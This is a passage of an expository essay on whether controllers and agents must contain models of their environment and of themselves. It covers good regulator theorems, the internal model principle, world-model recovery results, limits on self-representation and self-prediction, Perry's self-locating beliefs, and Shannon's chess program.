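Wentworth first gives the regulator only clues about the state, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from the clues and based its response on those probabilities alone, though it may not actually do this calculation.

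His main repair therefore adds a delay between the clues and the task. Suppose someone looks at the sky in the morning and writes a note. In the evening, they use only the note to decide whether to buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains the next day. The chance of rain is 20% after a clear sky, 60% after a hazy one, and 70% after a grey or red one.

If the ticket always costs 50p, the note only has to record whether to buy it. But if the price is unknown in the morning and might be 65p, the note has to distinguish a hazy sky from a grey one, because at that price the ticket is worth buying only if the chance of rain is 70%. Distinguishing grey from red isn't useful at any price. The shortest adequate note therefore records the chance of rain and omits the colour of the sky.

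Wentworth proves the general result under four conditions:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
- some information arrives early, and the regulator has to keep it until it decides;
- the regulator keeps as little information as possible;
- the possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task calls for different decisions.

The regulator must then store exactly the information contained in the probabilities of the system's states, though it can use any encoding. Like the causal states described earlier, the record does not distinguish between pasts that lead to the same forecasts.

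This is closer to what people usually mean by a model, since the regulator consults the record when the original evidence is no longer available. The third condition makes the record lossy. A regulator with unlimited memory could also record irrelevant details, such as the colour of the sky, and decide equally well.

### The internal model principle

A related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, goes back to work by Francis and Wonham in the 1970s. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post explaining the result, says it is usually stated as the claim that a feedback regulator "must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment".

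For example, suppose waves push a ship from side to side in a steady rhythm, and its autopilot senses only how far the ship has strayed from its heading. If the autopilot cancels their effect perfectly, the ship never strays, so the sensor gives no information about the waves. But the rudder still has to move in time with them, so the autopilot must produce the rhythm itself.

The general setting has three parts: an environment that produces disturbances and runs by itself, a "plant" such as the ship, and a controller such as the autopilot. Thobani sets out the assumptions of a general version that Wonham published in 2018:

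- Stability: the state of the environment determines the states of the controller and the plant.
- Detectability: when regulation is perfect, someone who knew the whole sequence of controller states could work out the state in which the environment started.
- Perfect regulation: the system stays in a set of target states, at least in the long run.
- Error feedback: while the system is in a target state, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.

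Under these assumptions, each environment state corresponds to a different controller state, and the two change in step. If two environment states corresponded to the same controller state, then with no errors to correct, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases. Nobody could then tell from the sequence which state the environment had started in, which contradicts detectability.

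The correspondence satisfies the commuting equation from the discussion of information loss but preserves all information about the environment's state, whereas a function that discards all information is enough for the good regulator theorem.

A reader of *The Internal Model Principle* objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The author largely agreed, but said the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they work.

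Thobani doubts that satisfying the theorem's conclusion is enough to make something a model, citing the spring in a bicycle's suspension. The spring's length corresponds one to one to the height of the ground under the front wheel. Regulation counts as perfect while the ground is level, and the length then stays the same without new input. The spring therefore meets the definition, though it doesn't predict anything. Thobani would require a model to make predictions that represent variables in the target and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

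In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define a model more broadly, as any system onto which the target maps in a way that satisfies the commuting equation. A model in this sense can lose information. It can also be trivial. For example, if a system consists of two parts that never interact, one of them counts as a model of the whole.

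They prove that whenever a controller is a model in the sense of the principle, an observer can also interpret it as updating beliefs about its environment. But these beliefs change only with time, never in response to what the controller observes. For example, an observer can read the autopilot's rhythm as a changing estimate of where the waves are, but no observation corrects that estimate while regulation is perfect.

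### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model in terms of beliefs and needs far fewer assumptions about the regulator. It treats an agent and its environment as two connected machines. At each step, the agent's state determines an action. The action and the environment's current state determine the environment's next state and a sensor signal. The signal and the agent's current state then determine the agent's next state.

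A simple thermostat fits this scheme. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor signals "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "warm" at 21 or above, and nothing at 20. The thermostat turns the heating on when it receives "cold" and off when it receives "warm". Its goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees.

| Heating and room now | Room next | Signal | Heating next |
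|---|---|---|---|
| On, 19° | 20° | None | On |
| On, 20° | 21° | Warm | Off |
| Off, 21° | 20° | None | Off |
| Off, 20° | 19° | Cold | On |

These four combinations of thermostat and room form a regulating set. A regulating set must contain at least one combination, every combination in it must meet the goal, and each must lead to another in the set. Once the system is in the set, it therefore keeps meeting the goal. An agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists. The goal can concern the agent, the environment or both, so the definition covers an animal that regulates its own temperature as well as a thermostat that regulates a room.

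The belief map follows directly from the regulating set. If x is a state of the agent, then:

B(x) = all environment states y for which the pair (x, y) is in the regulating set

The map gives 19 or 20 degrees when the heating is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. An observer can read these outputs as the thermostat's beliefs about the room.

To count as beliefs, they also have to change sensibly as evidence arrives. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees and turns on the heating can infer that it will be at 20 or 21 next. A "warm" signal then rules out 20. The consistency condition requires the agent's next belief to include every possibility that such a person could not rule out:

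if y is in B(x), and the agent's action takes the environment to y′ and produces signal s, then y′ must be in B(x′), where x′ is the agent's next state after signal s

The agent is allowed to forget, so its belief may include possibilities that the evidence rules out. After the "warm" signal, the heating turns off and the agent's belief becomes "20 or 21", although the evidence allows only 21.

By the main theorem, an agent is a good regulator with a given regulating set exactly when the corresponding beliefs meet three requirements. The beliefs must update consistently, at least one of the agent's states must have a belief that allows some possibility, and whatever the agent believes must imply that its goal is met.

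The proof is short because the two sides contain the same information in different forms. The consistency condition means that each combination in the regulating set leads to another in that set, and the other requirements also match one to one.

Virgo and colleagues' result therefore covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the room, the door and everything else are in some state in which the door stays open. This belief is consistent, because if it is true now, it will be true at the next step. However complicated the description of the environment is, none of that complexity is in the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and doubt that anyone should take it seriously.

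Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who follows up clues and questions witnesses. If the detective starts with three suspects and learns that the butler has an alibi, the detective's state changes, and the corresponding belief shrinks from three suspects to two. Each belief depends on what the detective has found out and guides what to investigate next. The thermostat is somewhere in between, with two beliefs that change in response to signals. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, but they suggest that triviality depends on how closely the agent and the environment are intertwined.

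The beliefs can also be false. If we take the thermostat to a room at 10 degrees, an observer who keeps the old interpretation will say that it wrongly believes the room is at 19 or 20. But the observer could choose another interpretation. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use, though the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. So their theorem supports Dennett's view of beliefs more directly than the view that a system contains representations regardless of how anyone describes it.

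### Recovering a model from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can pursue many different goals, anyone who observes its choices can use them to calculate how its environment works. They present this as a reply to Brooks, whose robots worked without a central map.

Their "world model" is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that AI researchers also use the term for predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

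The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities do not change over time, and there are at least two actions;
- the agent sees the full state and does not choose at random;
- for every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

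Suppose someone tells a robot to push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens 30% of the time. Before pushing, the robot must turn on either a red light or a green light. It succeeds with red if the door opens at most r times, and with green if the door opens more than r times.

The door opens at most twice with a probability of about 38%, and at most three times with a probability of about 65%. The best robot therefore chooses green when r is 2 and red when r is 3. Someone who knows nothing about the door can ask the robot about each value of r and see where its choice switches from green to red. A switch at 3 means the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time, and longer series of pushes narrow the range.

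If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. So an agent that does reasonably well on long enough goals, compared with the best possible agent, must contain accurate information about its environment, even if it usually fails. But for rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability, so an agent with limited abilities doesn't have to contain much information about them.

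The number of steps matters because an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes has to pick the best action, but doesn't have to estimate how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful information about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

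Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that make random choices, provided δ is below 1/2. A robot that tossed a coin to choose its light would always have at least half the best chance of success, so if δ were 1/2, its choices might reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as choosing between having the door open on all r pushes and having it stick on all m pushes.

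Cifuentes also proves that the result holds even if the agent cannot tell any of the environment's states apart. After turning on a light, the robot can wander and push things at random, and it will eventually push the door ten times without knowing it. It only has to know which light gives it the better chance. The result depends on the goals being about the real state of the world. If they are only about what the agent observes, and everything looks the same to it, an optimal agent does not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might also make the result false.

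In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves related results for agents that do well only on average. One is that an agent must store something about the past if it has to respond differently to two histories that end with the same observation. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

Similarly, Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that agents that can adapt to enough changes in the environment itself must have causal knowledge.

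### Existence and use

The five results use the word "model" for different things, and differ in how much a model can leave out.

| Result | What counts as a model | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | A response that is a function of the system's state | Everything about the state |
| Stored information | A record that matches the probabilities of the states | Details that do not affect those probabilities |
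| Internal model principle | Controller states that match the environment's states and change in step with them | Nothing about the environment's state |
| Attributed beliefs | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to the agent | Any distinction that regulation does not require |
| Recovery from choices | Probabilities that someone can calculate from the agent's choices | Mainly rare events |

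None of these proofs shows that the system contains a part it uses to make predictions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their theorem, which shows that the agent contains the information needed for prediction but not that it uses this information to plan.

Suppose an engineer used an accurate model of the environment to work out the best action for every goal and every possible history, stored the answers in a table, and deleted the model. A robot that followed the table would make the same choices as one that simulated the door before each push. Anyone could recover the door's probability from either robot's choices, but the first robot would only look up entries.

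Such a table would be impossibly large, since the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. A real agent would almost certainly need something more compact, and a model it can run is an obvious candidate. However, this argument relies on limited memory, which Richens and colleagues do not assume. Wentworth does assume that storing more information is a disadvantage. His result also shows more about how the regulator uses what it stores, because its earlier observations can affect its decisions only through the stored record. But the theorem does not specify how the regulator calculates the record or what it does with it afterwards.

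The theorems also establish little about self-models. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a system which regulates itself must have a model of its environment, but not that it must have one of itself. Richens and colleagues assume an agent that is competent at many goals, so a chess program that can only try to win does not meet their conditions. And if two programs always choose the same moves, no theorem about their choices can show that one predicts its own later moves while the other does not.

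Researchers can find out whether a system uses its inner states as a model by changing those states, as in the imagined experiment on the rat's map. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because assuming that an agent responds sensibly to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. The warning applies less when researchers measure the response instead of assuming it, since the agent could fail to respond sensibly.

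## Systems that describe themselves

Around 1900, the philosopher Josiah Royce discussed the example of a perfect map of England drawn on a field in England. The map has to show the field, so it has to show the map, which has to show the map on the map, and so on without end. As an exercise, programmers write programs that contain a complete model of themselves, even though such a program seems to face the same regress.

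### Minsky's M* and M**

Minsky described the self-knowledge of a person or machine, M, with two models. M's model of the world includes M*, a model of M itself, which M uses to answer ordinary questions such as how tall it is. M can answer a broader question, such as "What kind of thing am I?", only with M**, which contains general statements about M*, if it can answer at all. The answer therefore describes M's self-model and may not describe M correctly.

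Minsky used this scheme to explain why people believe they have a mind as well as a body. He thought a person's M* has two loosely connected parts, one for physical matters such as weight and position and the other for goals, meanings and social life. Each part is convenient for its own questions, and a physical theory that covered both would be impractical for everyday use. M** reflects this division, so people say they have a mind and a body, and would say so even if they were a single physical mechanism.

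He explained belief in free will in a similar way. People know rules for some of their behaviour but not for the rest, and they resent the idea that either rules or chance control them. They therefore add a third part, a will. They can say almost nothing about it, because they assign any regularity they notice to the part with rules.

Minsky offered these explanations as conjectures, without experiments. He expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about such questions as people are, and argued that the strength of their convictions would be evidence only about their self-models.

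### Stopping the regress

One way to stop the regress is to leave something out. Royce's map, for example, could show the field as a blank rectangle. Minsky pointed out that a machine's inner model of itself can be much simpler than the machine, and that the model inside that model can be empty.

But a machine can also print a complete description of itself and still have capacity for other work. The trick works in English too:

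> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the whole instruction. The quoted words don't need to contain another copy of themselves, because the instruction uses them twice. Self-printing programs, or quines, work the same way.

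A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 covers such programs. Number all possible programs, and let φₙ be the function that program n computes. Kleene's recursion theorem concerns any computable rule f that turns each program's number into the number of some program. For every such rule, there is a program n that behaves exactly as program f(n) does:

φₙ = φ_f(n)

In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) derives a self-printing program from this theorem. Let r(y) be the number of a program that ignores its input and prints y. A simple procedure can compute r(y) from y, so by the theorem there is an n for which programs n and r(n) behave alike. Program r(n) prints n, so program n prints its own number, from which anyone can recover its text.

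The theorem also implies that a programmer can begin any program with the step "get my own text". The program can then count its own lines or run that text on another input. Minsky had this in mind when he wrote that a machine can use an internal description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

If a program always runs its own text on its current input before it answers, each run starts another and none finishes. Suppose a programmer wants a program to work out its own answer, 0 or 1, and return the opposite. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, but its answer φₙ(x) would have to equal 1 − φₙ(x). Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this, so the program runs forever. More generally, no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Svozil concludes that a complete self-representation does not guarantee omniscience.

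*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that makes a bad choice by reasoning correctly about its own code. The program can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking $5 would bring in more money than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

If the program searches for long enough, it finds a proof of the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing", and so it takes the $5. Finding a proof would make the statement true. The program would take the $5, which makes the first half true, and the second half would be true because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can prove the statement itself. The program's self-description is complete,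 but it doesn't help the program compare what it will do with what it could have done.

### The program and its present state

A program's text usually stays the same while the program runs, but the contents of its memory change at every step. A machine can store the text in a fixed amount of space. Keeping a complete record of its present state is harder, because the record is part of that state.

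Suppose the whole machine has n bits of memory and the part that keeps the record has m. The whole has 2ⁿ possible states and the record has 2ᵐ. If m is smaller than n, at least two states of the whole must share a record, and each record covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ states on average. For example, a controller with 8 bits of memory that uses 2 of them to record its own state has 256 possible states and four possible records, so each record covers 64 states on average.

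A self-model of the present state must therefore lose information, even if models in general don't have to. The argument assumes that the parts of the machine can vary independently. If the rest of the memory always duplicated the record, the record would describe the whole state, but the extra memory would hold no additional information.

Minsky noted that a machine with enough memory can examine an earlier state of itself in full, but that it can't analyse exactly what it is doing at each step, because "it would never get past the first step". Suppose a machine has 1,000 bits of memory and at noon uses only 400, with zeros in the rest. It can copy the 400 bits into the empty space and study them. By the time the copy is finished, the machine is using 800 bits, so the copy describes the machine only as it was at noon.

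A machine that tried to keep a complete diary would fall further and further behind. In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil recalls that in 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper compared such a machine to Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel. Shandy can publish two volumes of his autobiography a year, but they cover much less of his life than he spends writing them.

### Measuring oneself

Counting bits works for computers, but a physical quantity such as position can have infinitely many values, so a part can have as many possible states as the whole. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer still can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects them.

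*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) argues that an observer within a system has to judge the state of the whole system from the observer's own state. The observer therefore can't distinguish between two states of the whole that differ only outside the observer, and every non-trivial system has at least one such pair. For example, a thermometer in a sealed room can show 20 degrees while the air molecules are in any of a vast number of arrangements.

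According to *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, a second observer may be able to check whether the first has observed perfectly, even if the first cannot, but the second has the same difficulty with their own state.

Svozil considers a further obstacle, that measuring something usually disturbs it. If every self-measurement changed the result it was meant to report, no such report could be correct. In classical physics, the disturbance can be made as small as desired, for example by using a very light pendulum to measure a very heavy one. Quantum physics sets a minimum, because the observer and the object must exchange at least one quantum. This rarely matters in practice. A phone uses some charge to measure its own battery, but too little to change the percentage on the screen.

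### Predicting oneself

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay asked what would happen if a scientist could describe your brain completely and showed you the description. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) argues that if the description is about your metabolism, you can believe it and nothing changes. If it is about your breathing, reading it may make you breathe faster, but the scientist can allow for this. Suppose you respond to a forecast of p breaths a minute by breathing 8 + p/2 times a minute. The scientist should forecast 16, because 8 + 16/2 is 16.

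If a scientist's description of your brain covers the part that changes when you come to believe the description, then believing it puts it out of date, so you would be wrong to believe it. MacKay concluded that such a description isn't "the truth", even if the scientist keeps it secret and it fits your brain exactly, because he held that anyone would be right to believe the truth.

This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. "Nobody in this room is thinking about Madagascar" can be true, but anyone in the room who came to believe it would make it false. MacKay's case shows that some truths about your present state would become false if you believed them, but other people can still believe them.

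Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* considers a device that does the opposite of any prediction revealed to it. A lamp could do this by turning on when it receives the message "off" and turning off when it receives "on". Anyone who has to send the lamp their forecast will be wrong, however much they know about it, but someone who sees the message and keeps their own forecast secret can be right every time. The difficulty depends on how the forecast affects the action, since a lamp that turned on for "on" and off for "off" would make every forecast come true. Systems that predict themselves often have this difficulty because their forecasts can influence their choices.

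Takács traces such paradoxes to Popper, who derived a limit on self-prediction from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. Popper considered a computer that must predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Gödel's work implies that the computer can't settle such questions. But an engineer could build a computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, and its responses would be easy to predict. Takács thinks the paradox of self-prediction shows that scientific determinism contradicts itself. However, the lamp follows fixed rules throughout, so it refutes only the claim that someone inside a deterministic world could always predict what will happen in it.

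David Wolpert has proved more general limits, using what he calls inference devices. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) introduces them with an agent who considers a yes-or-no question about some physical quantity and later gives the answer. Both the question and the answer are physical facts about the agent. Roughly, a device can infer the quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some state of the device guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?"

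*Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves that for every device there is some yes-or-no fact that it can't infer. For example, suppose a lamp is on exactly when the device answers "no". If the device is asked whether the lamp is on, either answer will be wrong. The result holds however fast or precise the device is, even if it answers after the event. A related proof in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* implies that prediction can't be circular among computers that meet a condition about independent inputs. If one can fully predict another, the second can't fully predict the first.

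Wolpert requires a device to be able to answer every question of the relevant kind correctly, so a single exception is enough for his results. A device could still infer everything its users care about.

### Physical systems in general

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) derive these limits from quantum theory. They assume a finite system that has a state separate from that of its surroundings and exchanges a limited number of bits with them. To interpret those bits, the system needs a standard of comparison, just as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick. The standard must itself be a physical part of the system.

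They argue that a standard that reads m bits generally needs more than m bits to specify its own workings, so it can't gather enough information to describe itself. They conclude that a system can't measure the complete relation between input and output for any of its own standards, and that one part of a system can't fully determine this relation for another part. Adding a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor also depends on standards it can't fully examine.

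They say the result for classical systems follows from a theorem about sealed boxes that Edward Moore published in 1956. Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp lit up on each of the first 1,000 presses. A different box could do the same and then fail to light on the next press. No finite series of tests rules out every such box.

You can't always tell from a copy of a program what function it computes, because by Rice's theorem no general method can determine this from a program's text. Many programs are still easy to understand, such as one that adds two numbers.

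Fields and colleagues conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory". Their theorem supports the weaker claim that a system can't build a complete self-model from its own observations or fully test one. They accept that systems can have and use self-models, and they point out that models of the environment face the same restrictions. Few people would call an engineer's knowledge of a light switch confabulation just because the switch might behave differently at the next press. For people, the better evidence is the psychological work that Fields and colleagues cite by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people explained their own behaviour using shared theories about its causes instead of the actual causes.

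None of these results rules out a partial self-model that is accurate enough to be useful. A phone has an enormous number of possible states, and its battery display can show only about a hundred values, but people still plan their day around that display. The results also don't prevent a system from storing its whole program, examining its past states or predicting most of its own actions.

### Of oneself, as oneself

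The philosopher John Perry described in 1979 how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail became thicker with each trip around the counter. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch.

Perry believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and from the start this was a true belief about himself. He could have seen himself in a mirror and thought, correctly, "that person is making a mess", without recognizing himself. But he only stopped to straighten the sack in his own cart when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Learning that John Perry was making a mess would have had the same effect only if he knew that he was John Perry.

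Machines can have the same problem. Suppose a camera on the ceiling of a warehouse gives ten robots a shared map, and the map shows robot 7 heading for a shelf. Robot 7 has an accurate model of itself, but unless its program connects "robot 7" on the map with the wheels it controls, it will treat this as information about another robot. Adding detail to the map doesn't supply the connection. David Lewis made the point with an example of two gods who know every fact about their world, though neither knows which of the two he is.

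A self-printing program can also lack this connection. Another program could contain the same text as a description of something else. The text would be a self-model in Perry's sense only if the program used it to make decisions about itself, such as whether it has time to finish a calculation.

In *Self awareness*, Dmytry imagines an animal that likes to groom an object that is always nearby. If the animal could talk, it might call the object "foobar", and we would translate this as "self" without hesitation. The example comes from a criticism of the mirror test, in which experimenters mark an animal and see whether it uses a mirror to find the mark. An animal could pass by matching what it sees in the mirror with what it likes to groom, without identifying either as itself, while one that has a concept of itself could fail because it is bad at matching patterns.

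Perry's shopper example suggests a way to check whether "foobar" should be translated as "self". If "foobar is in danger" makes the animal run away, and "foobar is hungry" makes it eat, then "foobar" functions like "I". But if the animal only grooms foobar, and would use the same word for a kitten that never left its side, then "self" is a poor translation.

Many animals may not need a symbol for themselves. A commenter in the thread suggested that an animal could walk to an apple by representing the apple as getting closer, and could represent hunger as a feature of the world. Perry later made a similar point about simple creatures. If an animal's stomach signals only that animal's hunger, the signal doesn't need to identify whose hunger it is. A symbol for oneself becomes useful when the same source, such as a mirror, gossip or a camera on the ceiling, can carry information about oneself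 or about others.

### Three accounts of the human self-model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that nobody is or has a self. In his view, there are only organisms with self-models, and these models are "transparent", which means that people don't recognise them as models. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and a person's hidden real hand at the same time. Many people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. They know that it is made of rubber, but they have no access to the brain processes that produce the feeling.

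A robot that mistook its map for the warehouse would still need to know which robot it was, so transparency alone would not solve robot 7's problem. Metzinger adds that signals from inside the body constantly feed the self-model and anchor it to one organism.

Attention is the process by which the brain handles some signals more fully than others. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, the attention schema, much as it uses a model of the arm to control the arm. The schema leaves out nerve cells and the competition between signals. When someone attends to an apple, the schema depicts their attention as something like an invisible grasp that the mind has on the apple. In Graziano's theory, people who say they are aware of the apple are reporting what the schema contains.

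On this account the simplification is useful, because a model of every nerve cell would be too slow and use too many resources to control attention. But the need to control attention does not prove that the schema exists, because a system can succeed without a model. The golfer on ground that slopes towards the hole, for example, sinks every putt without any information about where the hole is. Critics also object that Graziano explains why people say they have experiences, but not why they have them. He replies that what needs explaining is why people say they have them.

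Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, proposed in a 2024 series of essays that people learn their self-models the same way they learn about everything else. The cortex learns to predict what it encounters, including its own activity. The idea of an apple represents an apple, and the thought "the apple is on my mind" represents the fact that this idea is active in the cortex.

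A self-model can be right in some respects and wrong in others. If someone experiences a process in their own brain as a spirit floating in the room, their model may correctly predict what the process does, even though the spirit's location doesn't correspond to anything real. People learn these models, so different people can have different ones.

Byrnes and Graziano both describe self-models that omit some things and add others. The attention schema omits nerve cells and includes an invisible grasp that doesn't exist.

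### Running oneself

A system can also find out what it would do by doing a trial run, as a chess program does when it calls itself with less lookahead. The trial run doesn't need a description of the system, but it is less clear whether the run itself represents the system.

Minsky thought a program could "use itself as its own model". Philosophers who defend the simulation theory of mindreading think people do something similar. To predict what a friend will do after missing a train, you imagine missing it yourself and see what you decide. You don't need a theory of how you make decisions. You could predict your own behaviour in the same way.

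Part of a thing can represent the whole. A tailor's sample, for example, represents a roll of cloth by being a piece of it. The customer learns the cloth's colour and weave from the sample because the sample has them too.

The critic in the LessWrong thread objected that a program running itself involves no abstraction, but that matters only if models have to leave something out. A stronger objection is that programs often call themselves without representing anything about themselves. For example, a common sorting program splits a list in two, calls itself on each half, and merges the results. The inner calls do part of the sorting but don't predict how the program will sort something later, so we wouldn't call them a self-model.

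A self-call represents the program's behaviour only if the program uses the result as a stand-in for something it would do. Even then, the result may not be about the program as itself. You can use the same imagined train journey to predict your friend's decision or your own, and it becomes a prediction about you when you use it to plan your own day.

Running a description of oneself also differs from running oneself. Minsky compared the difference to learning an instrument. A beginner works through the rules of musical notation for each note and can examine the next step before taking it, while an experienced player plays without doing this. Similarly, a program that interprets its own text can stop before a step and examine it, whereas a program that only calls itself gets back a result. Both may be able to predict what they will do, but only the program that interprets its own text has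 a description of how it does it.

### The four tests applied to the self

Every system, taken as a whole, passes the correspondence test as a model of itself, because everything corresponds perfectly to itself. The test is informative when the self-model is a separate part of the system, such as a robot's record of its arm's length. In a trial run, much of the correspondence is automatic, because the same code produces both the run and the behaviour.

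To test whether a system's use of a self-model depends on the correspondence between the model and its target, experimenters have to change one and leave the other alone. This is easy with a stored record. If someone fits a longer arm to the robot without updating the record, the robot will reach too far. With a trial run, editing the shared code changes both the model and its target, so experimenters would have to interfere with the inner run alone and see whether the system's decisions get worse.

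Stored records and trial runs also go wrong in different ways. A stored record can become out of date. A trial run always uses the current code, but it can still be wrong if the conditions differ, as when someone who has just eaten a large lunch predicts that they won't want any cake that evening.

The remaining test is whether the system can use the model when its target is absent or only imagined. A system is never absent from itself, but it can consider states it isn't in. Someone standing on the bank of a frozen pond can imagine being on the ice. A phone's battery display fails this test if it only shows the present charge, but the phone passes if it can also work out how long the battery would last in power-saving mode.

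A system can pass all four tests without representing itself as itself. Robot 7 could use the warehouse map to steer around robot 7, be wrong about where robot 7 is, and plan for where robot 7 will be in a minute, all while treating robot 7 as another robot. An engineer could check whether it identifies robot 7 as itself by marking a hole in the floor just ahead of robot 7 on the map and seeing whether the robot brakes.

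## Chess programs taken apart

A programmer can read every line of a hand-written chess program, so nobody has to guess how it works. If two people have read all of it and still disagree about whether it contains a model, they disagree about what counts as a model.

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) divides a chess program into nine subprograms and a master program. One subprogram makes a move on a board in memory, six each list the moves of one type of piece, one lists all the legal moves in a position, and one scores the position. The master program uses the others to carry out a minimax search. Later engines are far stronger, but they still generate moves, score positions and search.

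### The move generator

Shannon's program stores the board as a list of 64 numbers, one for each square. An empty square is 0, a White pawn is 1, a White king is 6, and Black's pieces have the same numbers with minus signs. To list a bishop's moves, the program reads the next square along a diagonal. If the square is empty, the program lists the move and reads the square beyond it. If an opposing piece stands there, the program lists the capture and stops. If one of its own pieces stands there, it stops without listing a move.

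If you move a wooden bishop and then write down the board as 64 numbers, you get the same numbers as if you write down the board first and let the program move the bishop. The generator therefore satisfies the commuting equation, at least for bishops.

Castling is different, because a player may not castle with a king that has already moved. If White's king steps forward and comes back, the 64 numbers are the same as if it had never moved, so a program with only those numbers can't list the legal moves correctly in both cases. This map merges two states with different futures, as the division of the counter into halves does. Shannon noted that a full program needs a few extra numbers for such facts, but left them out of the outline.

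The generator passes all four tests. Its lists match the rules of chess. If a programmer changed the bishop routine so that bishops could pass through other pieces, the program would be wrong about chess and would plan captures it could never make. The program also applies the generator almost entirely to positions that aren't on the real board.

The accounts disagree about whether a chess program's board, stored as a list of numbers, is a model. Their answers depend on what the target is, and the code can't settle that. If the target is a wooden chess set, the list is a projection and Kühne would call it a model. If the target is the game, the board in memory is simply another chessboard, and the program contains a copy of the game, which Kühne wouldn't call a model and Minsky would call a perfect one. Two programs that play each other entirely in memory are really playing chess, whereas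 a simulated storm produces no real rain.

### Shannon's formula

Shannon's example of an evaluation function is:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The totals are for kings (k), queens (q), rooks (r), bishops (b), knights (n), pawns (p) and legal moves (m), and for doubled (d), backward (s) and isolated (i) pawns, which are hard to defend. The 200 makes losing the king worse than losing all the other pieces combined. Shannon meant the formula as an illustration, and called 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

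Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, but White also has two isolated pawns and four fewer legal moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so White is slightly ahead.

Suppose that White is a queen ahead, everything else is equal, and it is White's turn. Black threatens checkmate, and White cannot stop it.

| Depth of search | Positions that the program scores | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
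| None | The present one | +9 |
| One ply | Those after each White move | About +9 |
| Two plies | Those after each White move and Black's best reply | −191 |

The last score is 9 − 200 = −191, because the program counts a mated king as a lost one. This is the best score White can get, since every White move allows the mate.

The formula fails here because it counts only what is on the board. Shannon warned that such formulas make sense only in quiet positions. In the middle of a queen exchange, for example, White is a queen ahead for one ply, until Black recaptures. Shannon therefore proposed that a program follow checks and captures further than other moves, and score only quiet positions.

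### Values that agree with each other

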